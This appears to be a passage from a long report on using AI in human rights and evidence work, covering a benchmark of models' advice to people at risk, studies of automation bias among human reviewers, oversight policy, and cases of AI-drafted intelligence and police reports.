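The benchmark consists of 400 fictional first-person messages, set in more than 80 regions and based on conditions documented by UN agencies and human rights groups. Each writer asks for help without stating the constraint that matters most. In one message, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. To check that the messages contained enough clues, the researchers showed 200 of them,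 chosen at random, to people from the regions concerned, who recognised the situation in 94.5% of cases.

Fifteen models answered all 400 messages. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of human annotators on a subset. Every model scored lower on advice than on understanding the situation, by 24% on average.

| Model | Understands the situation | Advice is feasible | Tone fits | Advice is safe |
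|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |

Stronger models gave more feasible advice, but it was hardly any safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on feasibility than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on safety. Models that did better overall had a wider gap between how caring their advice sounded and how safe it was to follow.

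The models' tendency to recommend going to the authorities matters most for investigators. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models suggested telling the local authorities. They also suggested that a woman being pressured to marry her rapist go to the police. An investigator who asks a model whether to pass a witness's file to a local prosecutor could likewise be advised to do so, even though the prosecutor may work for the people who ordered the strike.

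The test uses only English messages, its main scores come from one automated judge, and it compares models with each other instead of with human caseworkers, some of whom would surely give bad advice too. It also tests advice to a person in trouble, not decisions about evidence. Still, Iranmanesh and colleagues give investigators good reason to ask the witness what could happen to her, and to check with someone who knows the town. She may have a reason for secrecy that isn't in any document, and only she can give consent, however well a model predicts her answer.

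### Law, proof and approval

Legal classification depends on facts that a video rarely contains. The strike on the market can be a war crime only if there was an armed conflict. Any use of force between two states is enough to start one. Violence within a single state qualifies only if it is sufficiently intense and the armed group is sufficiently organised. A language model can list these requirements, match them with the evidence and identify any that the evidence doesn't yet support.

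Problems arise when a tool assigns a legal classification automatically. Palmieri and colleagues criticise DarkLens, a proposed tool that would match material from the dark web (sites accessible only with special software) to different countries' criminal codes without human review or any indication of which country's law applied. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center recommend getting advice from lawyers who know the jurisdiction, where feasible. Such a lawyer should choose the applicable law and look for any fact that would change the classification, such as ammunition stored behind a market's fish stalls.

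A single weak link can also undermine a finding that looks well supported. Suppose that naming the brigade requires five things: the clip is authentic, it shows the market, it dates from that day, the fragment comes from a certain missile, and only this brigade had such missiles. If investigators are 90% sure of each, and the possible errors are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

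If a finding depends on five independent statements, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. That is more likely than not, but far from "beyond reasonable doubt". AI can do this calculation, and it can argue for rival explanations, which the Protocol encourages investigators to develop. But the 90% figures are judgements, and a model may combine five probable statements into one sentence that sounds certain. The people responsible for the finding have to go through all the evidence and decide whether it convinces them. They should also write down what would change their minds.

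Before final approval, software can check that each citation leads to a real item and that the dates agree. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center want reports to identify gaps and uncertainties, and recommend peer review where confidentiality permits. They also note that heads of investigations often have to testify and must be able to answer questions about their teams' methods and decisions. Approvers can therefore test a finding by asking whether they could defend it against a hostile lawyer without relying on the fact that the system produced it.

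| Decision | What AI can contribute | How it fails | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Metadata, older copies, signs of editing | Compressed or faceless footage; false alarms | Weigh the score with other evidence; seek the original |
| Place and time | Suggested locations, shadow calculations | A real place with a false event | Check the detail that supports the claim |
| Independence | Groups copies, finds early uploads | Misses private channels | Ask sources how they know |
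| Credibility | Lists contradictions | Mistakes consistency for honesty | Hear the witness and the explanation |
| Consent and safety | Finds identifying details | Trusts dangerous institutions | Ask the person concerned |
| Legal classification | Matches facts with legal elements | Applies the wrong law, misses context | Choose the law and justify the label |
| Standard of proof | Rival explanations, missing evidence | Turns probability into certainty | Decide whether the evidence persuades |
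| Final approval | Checks citations and dates | Makes a weak report look finished | Accept, refuse or later withdraw the finding |

### Three reasons that people often confuse

The last column of the table mixes different reasons for leaving a decision to a person. One is accuracy, because the machine makes more mistakes than a careful investigator. Another is answerability, because someone must explain a finding and correct it if it is wrong. A third is the idea that a witness or an accused person is owed a hearing by another human being, however well a machine might decide.

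Most complaints about deepfake detectors are about accuracy, and they become weaker reasons to leave detection to people as AI improves. If a detector had proved accurate on compressed footage of explosions, in many languages and against deliberate attempts to fool it, it would make little sense to prefer an analyst's impression of the pixels.

The opposing case, which Cummings made about automated weapons, goes further: insisting on human judgement can do harm. Suppose a tool is right about 970 of 1,000 clips, and a reviewer overrules it 80 times. In 20 of those cases the reviewer catches a real mistake, and in 60 the tool was right. The number of errors has risen from 30 to 70. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the machine helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements:

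$$P(\text{reviewer right} \mid \text{reviewer and tool disagree}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each extra error could mean that a real massacre is disbelieved or an innocent officer is listed as a suspect. It does not help the victims or the officer that a human made the mistake. People also favour the explanation they thought of first, and are bad at judging from someone's manner whether they are lying. When investigators repeat a reliable machine's checks, they have less time to interview survivors.

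This argument seems right, but it applies best where someone can later establish the correct answer. Testers can make fakes, or film at a known place and time, and count the errors. It is much harder to find a group of war crimes witnesses and know for certain which of them told the truth. General tests of knowledge are a poor substitute. Palmieri and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. But in a test based on analysts' actual work, no model wrote acceptable reports on complex attackers. Newer models may well do better, but investigators would need to test them on the work itself.

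### What remains if the machine is better

Even if a detector made only one mistake in a million clips, someone would still have to decide to rely on it, notice when a new camera or generator made the old tests irrelevant, and explain the choice to a court. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley require that users understand automated processes and that either the users or the developers can explain them in court. Investigators therefore remain answerable for using a detector, however accurate it becomes. But they can answer for using a well-tested instrument without repeating its work, and courts hear about DNA tests on this basis.

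The officer in the earlier example wants to know why the report named him, and he needs someone with the power to remove his name. Both the explanation and the correction require a person who understands the file and has authority over it. An organisation could be answerable in other ways without any individual, by buying insurance, publishing its error rate and compensating the people it wrongly accuses. That would be better than what many victims of error get now, but it would not be enough for the officer.

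Much of the usual case for human hearings is about accuracy, because people who can speak for themselves correct mistakes. If that were the only reason people are owed a hearing, a sufficiently accurate machine would remove the need for one. Any defence of hearings has to admit that an innocent prisoner would presumably prefer an accurate machine to a sympathetic judge who gets the case wrong.

But a conviction also condemns someone, and that person has a claim to face the people who convict them and try to change their minds. A model can process a plea for mercy, but it will not have to live with refusing it. The law partly reflects this. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right to human intervention in some automated decisions without having to show that the algorithm is inaccurate. For witnesses, the claim is more personal. A woman who describes how her son died may want a person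 to have heard it. Other witnesses would rather type their account to a machine than tell a stranger, and investigators should let them choose.

This claim covers far fewer decisions than the call for "human judgement" suggests. People are owed a human hearing on whether to believe them, expose them to danger or condemn them, but not a human calculation of the sun's angle. Even in those hearings, a machine that is more accurate than people can be useful for raising objections. An investigating body could let a well-tested system reopen a case in the suspect's favour, or stop a publication it flags as dangerous, but not, by itself, convict anyone or release a name. The innocent prisoner would then still benefit from the machine's accuracy.

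### Where organisations draw the line

The *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* of HURIDOCS, the developer of Uwazi, sets rules for the organization's own staff. It covers office work such as communications, coding and support for partners, and is not a manual for verifying evidence. It bars staff from using AI to make final decisions about people, including hiring, performance evaluation, personal security assessments and dismissal. A decision tree in the same document is broader and rules out AI for final decisions about "people, assessments, or outputs". The main text might allow a staff member to let a model decide whether a video is genuine, because that is not a decision about a person, but the decision tree would forbid it.

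Staff must also keep sensitive data and partners' material out of AI tools unless they have clearance, and must review all AI output before using it. If they share the result outside the organisation, they add a disclosure that names the tool and its purpose and confirms that a person reviewed and finalised the text. Fixing a line of code or rephrasing an email needs no formal notice. The policy itself includes a disclosure that staff used ChatGPT for a first structure and then revised the text closely.

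Olgado's *Slowing down without standing still* explains that HURIDOCS started from what its staff were already doing and matched the rules to the risk of each task. The policy's ban on AI decisions about people is sensible because it does not depend on how many mistakes current models make, so it will not need to change with the next release. The review requirement is weaker because the policy does not say what a reviewer must compare the output with, so someone could truthfully sign the disclosure after reading a fluent summary once.

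The wider research literature has the same gap. In July 2026 Palmieri and colleagues surveyed 74 studies of AI in open-source investigation, most of them on intelligence and cyber threats. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collection and twelve with analysis, but only six with verification and four with human review. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that language models help with collection and sorting, while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support.

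According to the survey's summary, researchers had proposed some form of human oversight in five of nine areas of application and validated it in "<1/9". The detailed ratings clarify this fraction, with partial evaluation in three areas and full evaluation in none. They also list full or partial proposals in six areas, so the count of five is approximate. No study of agentic systems, which choose their own tools and carry out several steps in a row, had tested whether the proposed oversight worked.

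The survey has its own weaknesses. It covers hand-picked studies, many of the models are old, and it describes an earlier system by its lead author as the central paper in the field. The missing tests are still a problem, because the case for keeping analysts in charge of verification assumes that they will catch the machine's errors. In one small experiment that Palmieri and colleagues cite, ten professional threat hunters read genuine reports on cyberattacks mixed with fakes from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They were as likely to believe the fake reports as the real ones.

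## Why human reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps

The threat hunters at least had to make up their own minds about each report. A person who reviews AI output starts with an answer already on the screen, which makes its errors harder to notice and can lead to automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that audit computer code, draws on earlier research about people that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss what the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves the sentence "The witness saw a launcher belonging to the brigade" although the witness was unsure. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the summary leaves out his account of a second missile.

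Researchers first studied the problem in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article on language models, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Hospitals had the same problem long before chatbots. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

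*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these percentages don't apply directly to hospitals.

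### What makes errors harder to catch

A false sentence from a language model reads as well as a true one, whereas a badly scanned page looks unreliable. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, some trainee family doctors named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled a case in which an answer had nearly influenced them too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency itself increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

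Time pressure matters because approving a summary takes seconds, while checking it against a recording can take hours. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. Tight deadlines have a similar effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which limited time strengthened anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees.

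Rare errors create a different problem. If a tool makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 500 and a reviewer checks 20 each working day, she will see one about every five weeks. She gets almost no practice at recognising mistakes, and each correct summary gives her another reason to check the next one less carefully. A more accurate tool therefore makes her job harder, although the total number of errors in the files may still fall.

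Reviewers can also lose their own skill at the task. A translator who only approves machine translations may eventually struggle to translate unaided, and then has little to compare the machine's version with. Experiments that last an afternoon can't measure this loss of skill, which *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats as a long-term risk of relying on decision aids.

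### What happens when people check language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

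Half of their cases contained no planted error, so the loss on the other half was presumably about twice as large. The trial measured how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better alone.

A much larger comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), does include people working alone. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the 3,957 items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was similar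 to that of people working alone, at 61.7%.

With assistance, however, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Accuracy therefore fell where human correction was needed, and the average hid both changes. The raters also recognised 81.2% of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the assistance caused the differences.

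Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check ten figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants corrected 82% of the wrong figures with errors like swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. In a case file, a misspelt village name is like a swapped digit, while calling a man the "commander" of troops he merely travelled with does more damage and is closer to the errors participants usually missed.

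Participants who distrusted AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Offering a bonus to the best-performing tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Human review improved accuracy in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the average person 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

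Jain and colleagues then showed people the search results and web page quotations the AI had gathered, but not its verdict. This evidence helped when the hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, after practice had raised people's unaided accuracy to 82.7%, the evidence no longer helped, and verdicts with confidence scores made people less accurate.

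Showing the AI's reasoning worked better with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought no significant gain. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when it was at the top of the list, compared with about 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

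Part of this advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but when it listed possible diagnoses, it put the right one first in only 65%. Still, a radiologist can often tell that a step doesn't follow from the scan. Jain and colleagues' participants had no special training in fact-checking, which may explain why the AI's reasoning misled them.

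Older research also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four, and the three with much weaker evidence of bias, had tested experts on tasks resembling their real work. Many of the others had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who did and did not receive a chatbot's assessments. That suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, although it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment. But the doctors in Pakistan had both expertise and training in AI, and the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points.

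### When oversight becomes an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green draws a harsher conclusion from the earlier evidence, arguing that people cannot reliably perform the role any of these policies give them. He argues that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject.

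One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in such predictions, but let judges use them if they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it may only support a decision the judge has already reached. If it can change the sentence, it has to be good enough to do so, and asking the judge to be careful doesn't make it good enough.

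Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who build and deploy a system to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to deploy it had much more influence than the detective over how many false matches officers would see.

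Elish (2019) had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car, all of whom had limited control over what the machine was doing.

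The investigator who approved the one-page summary after a minute is in the same position. Tracing, as the philosophers define it, requires a person who understood the system and accepted responsibility beforehand, but a person can become a crumple zone just by having their name on the form. A duty to be "aware" of automation bias, like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, can make her position worse if her employer can later say she was warned.

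Green wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. If the algorithm is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, he would have the agency improve it or abandon it. He doesn't want to simply remove people and let the algorithms run alone.

People who want to repair oversight can point to some successes. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could help somewhat. Jain and colleagues got better results from people and AI together than from either alone. Shi and colleagues calculate that someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of their items, almost 13 points more than Sonnet. But their attempts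 to find a rule for choosing between the two failed. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better of the two sources.

Documentation also seems to suit repair better than the cases Green discusses because an investigator can compare a summary with the recording the same day, while a judge can't yet check whether a defendant will be arrested next year. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task from scratch, and a link from each sentence to the right moment in the recording makes checking easy. Green still seems right about the burden of proof. A war crimes unit should test its review process on real interviews before relying on reviewed summaries. If reviewers miss most of the hesitations that the summaries leave out, marking the files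 "reviewed" will only make the summaries more persuasive.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 statements for a report and 40 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 28 and leaves 12. How many remain after a second reviewer depends on *c*, the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches:

$$\text{errors left} = 40 \times (1 - 0.7) \times (1 - c)$$

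If the second reviewer is equally good and fully independent, *c* is 0.7 and about 4 errors remain, compared with about 8 if *c* is 0.3. In either case, the second reviewer might catch 70% of the errors in a fresh document, so individual scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Independence in this sense is rare even when two people never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. To illustrate this with Beck and colleagues' catch rates, suppose 30 of the 40 errors are slips, such as a wrong digit, and 10 are errors of interpretation.

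| Kind of error | In the draft | Share each reviewer catches | Left after one reviewer | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 30 | 82% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Errors of interpretation | 10 | 31% | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| All | 40 | 69% | 12.3 | 5.7 |

Each reviewer catches 69% of errors overall, but the second catches just over half of those the first missed. Most of the errors they both miss involve interpretation. If the second reviewer were instead a specialist who caught 80% of interpretation errors, only about 2 of the 40 errors would remain, a better result than adding a third generalist would give.

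The table assumes that neither reviewer influences the other. In practice, the second reviewer often sees the same AI draft and the first reviewer's approval, which can make *c* fall much further. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have seen the same AI suggestion, their agreement may make their work look better than it is, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

A second reader should therefore begin with the source. For the interview about the launcher, that means listening to the recording and writing down the main points, and how sure the witness was of each, before opening the summary. This is slower, but it is the best protection against errors of omission. Someone who reads only the summary can ask whether each sentence is true, but can't tell what was left out. The experimental support is indirect, because Jain and colleagues did not test a second reader who checks for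 omissions. They showed that sources without a verdict helped people, and that a majority vote over several people working separately was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals.

### Other remedies

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a procedure that makes people think before they can rely on the machine, for example by asking for their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But people may then ignore good advice as well. Spitzer and colleagues mention research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped if they came afterwards. Judging first therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong suggestion is worse than missing a good one, such as when a statement names a suspect.

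Splitting a task into smaller questions can have a similar effect if people answer those questions themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's top two answers did better when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance. Shi and colleagues also tried letting the model fill in the subtasks it was confident about, which came to 96% of subtasks on one set of questions. Accuracy on the items the model had got wrong then fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An investigator who receives a checklist that is already filled in will probably do no better.

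Workload limits are easy to justify, but there is little direct evidence for them. None of these experiments compared light and heavy workloads. An organisation can at least work out how much time its own procedure requires. If listening to the key passages of an interview takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can handle 35 interviews in seven hours without a break, so a unit that sets a quota of 60 is accepting that some will not be properly checked. Having staff summarise some interviews without AI might also preserve their skills, and would provide human summaries to compare with the AI's.

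Another AI could give a cheaper second opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors to assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped.

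The test probably overstated how well the AI checkers work. A researcher had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the models giving the ratings to make the same ones. Models share many of the mistakes they make on their own. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means both sources fail on exactly the same items. Sonnet and Google's Gemini scored 0.60, while people and models scored 0.41. A second model is therefore more likely than a person to approve a false statement that the first model accepted. The AI checker's approval could also persuade a tired reviewer to skip the recording.

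AI checkers are most useful when they can add to a reviewer's checks but not remove any. A model might flag sentences for her to compare with the source, but she would still do every check she would have done without it. Some checks don't need a language model. An ordinary program can test whether every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the transcript, and it won't miss an invented quotation because it sounds right.

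### What correction rates and review times can show

Organisations that want to prove their oversight is real often count how many outputs reviewers change. Some official guidance encourages this by warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often. But the count mixes useful changes with harmful ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes "corrective overriding", when a person rejects wrong advice, from "detrimental overriding", when a person rejects right advice. Accepting advice can likewise be correct or detrimental. If *e* is the share of statements that are wrong, *d* the share of errors the reviewer detects, and *f* the share of correct statements she needlessly changes, then

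$$\text{correction rate} = e \times d + (1 - e) \times f$$

The organisation sees only the total. Three reviewers who each change 28 of 1,000 statements can leave very different reports behind:

| Reviewer | Errors in the draft | Errors corrected | Correct statements made wrong | Correction rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | 0 | 2.8% | 12 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 28 | 2.8% | 68 |
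| C | 200 | 28 | 0 | 2.8% | 172 |

A target for corrections would make matters worse, since the easiest way to reach it is to change things that were correct. Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the right value for every figure they rejected. The extra work led people to correct less and accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy did not fall.

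Planting errors in a text makes it possible to measure *d* separately from the rest. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts this way, by inserting contradictory numbers, reversed conclusions and descriptions that did not match the figures. A human rights group could do the same with copies of its own summaries, by changing a death toll, turning a denial into an admission, or deleting a witness's doubt. The mix of errors matters because a reviewer who catches 82% of planted typing errors may still miss most errors of interpretation. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%.

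The group has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before a document is sent out, because a fake admission in a real case file would do serious harm. It also shouldn't expect planted errors alone to keep reviewers alert. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three correct ones, and both halves did about equally well on the rest. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed might help more.

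Review times are informative mainly when they are impossibly short, like the one minute spent on the summary of the two-hour interview. A long review time proves much less, since the reviewer may have left the window open during a phone call. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were. After adjusting for other differences between people, they found that those who took longer caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. A log of which passages the reviewer played would be more informative than review time, because it records whether she listened to the evidence that could have changed her mind.

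None of these figures shows whether a reviewer can stop a bad summary. If nobody in a unit has ever refused a summary, the tool may be excellent, or staff may believe that refusing would count against them. The unit could find out by planting a summary that everyone should refuse, then checking whether anyone does and what happens to the refusal.

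## Official reports drafted with AI

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot. Officials found the mistake only when forces were preparing to board the ship.

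The story rests on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), and the Pentagon did not comment. Some details may be wrong, but the account is specific enough to show where someone could have caught the error.

### How the error reached the commanders

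The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst could have checked the manifest for them or asked which source stated that conclusion. Suppose the manifest listed industrial valves and an intercepted message mentioned a shipment for a weapons programme. Both could be accurate even if the valves were unrelated to that shipment. Someone who read both would see that the chatbot had guessed the connection.

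The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This was another chance to check the finding, because a template can require a source for every statement and a label on every inference. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers used to have good reason to trust that format, because an analyst who had filled in all the headings had probably also done the work. A program can now fill them in within seconds, so the format is no longer evidence that anyone examined the sources.

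Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Any of them could have asked to see the manifest before aircraft took off. Officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the planned boarding, according to the CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They then learned that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

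That check worked, and the ship continued its voyage. But intercepting a ship takes time, whereas a false report about a lorry full of missiles might lead to a strike within minutes. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and no single standard exists for verifying the systems' output. All parts of the military could require commanders to see the underlying source of any claim that would justify force. This rule would apply even when nobody knew that an analyst had used a chatbot.

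### Police reports from body-camera audio

Police reports also have a familiar format, and prosecutors and judges rely on them heavily. In 2024, Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, introduced a program called Draft One. It transcribes the sound from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for details the officer must add. The officer edits the draft and signs the report. Because the program initially worked only from sound, the draft left out anything visible that no one mentioned, such as a suspect's nod or a knife on a table.

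Axon and some of its customers reported large time savings. But in a randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports, published in 2024 by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, AI assistance made no significant difference to how long reports took to write. Editing may have used up the time that drafting saved. The evidence on quality is thinner. In Axon's own blind comparison, AI-assisted reports did at least as well as officers' unaided ones on qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence. Readers still have to watch the footage to check whether a coherent report is true.

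The best-known error comes from Heber City, Utah, where police were testing AI report-writing software in late 2025. A draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. An officer is unlikely to sign a report with such an obvious error, but prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described a more worrying case in 2024. An otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The prosecutors told police that they would not accept reports written with AI, partly because officers certify that their reports are true and may lose credibility in later cases if they overlook a false statement.

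An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything down may also come to remember the event as the draft describes it. This matters because whether a search was lawful often depends on what the officer noticed and believed at the time, which the report is supposed to record. Writing a few sentences from memory before reading the draft would preserve an independent account, though this would take some of the time the software is meant to save.

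Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires police to disclose when they use AI to write a report and to certify that the report is accurate. California's SB 524 goes further, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police who write a report fully or partly with AI must disclose this prominently in the report and name each program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the program used. The vendor may not sell or share the material for its own purposes, but may use it to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system.

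Keeping the first draft is probably the most useful of these requirements, because without it nobody can tell which statements the officer added, corrected or left in place. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not store its original drafts. An Axon manager had explained that storing them would create "disclosure headaches" for customers.

The law has gaps, however. Officers have to review the report but not the footage, so they could comply by reading a draft carefully and trusting it. The definition covers programs that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, which may leave out an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types notes. Under SB 524, a draft does not count as an officer's statement. That is fair to an officer who deletes an invented threat, because a defence lawyer should not be able to present the invention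 as the officer's first version of events. The lawyer still has good reason to see the draft, since a program that invented one threat may have invented something else that the officer missed.

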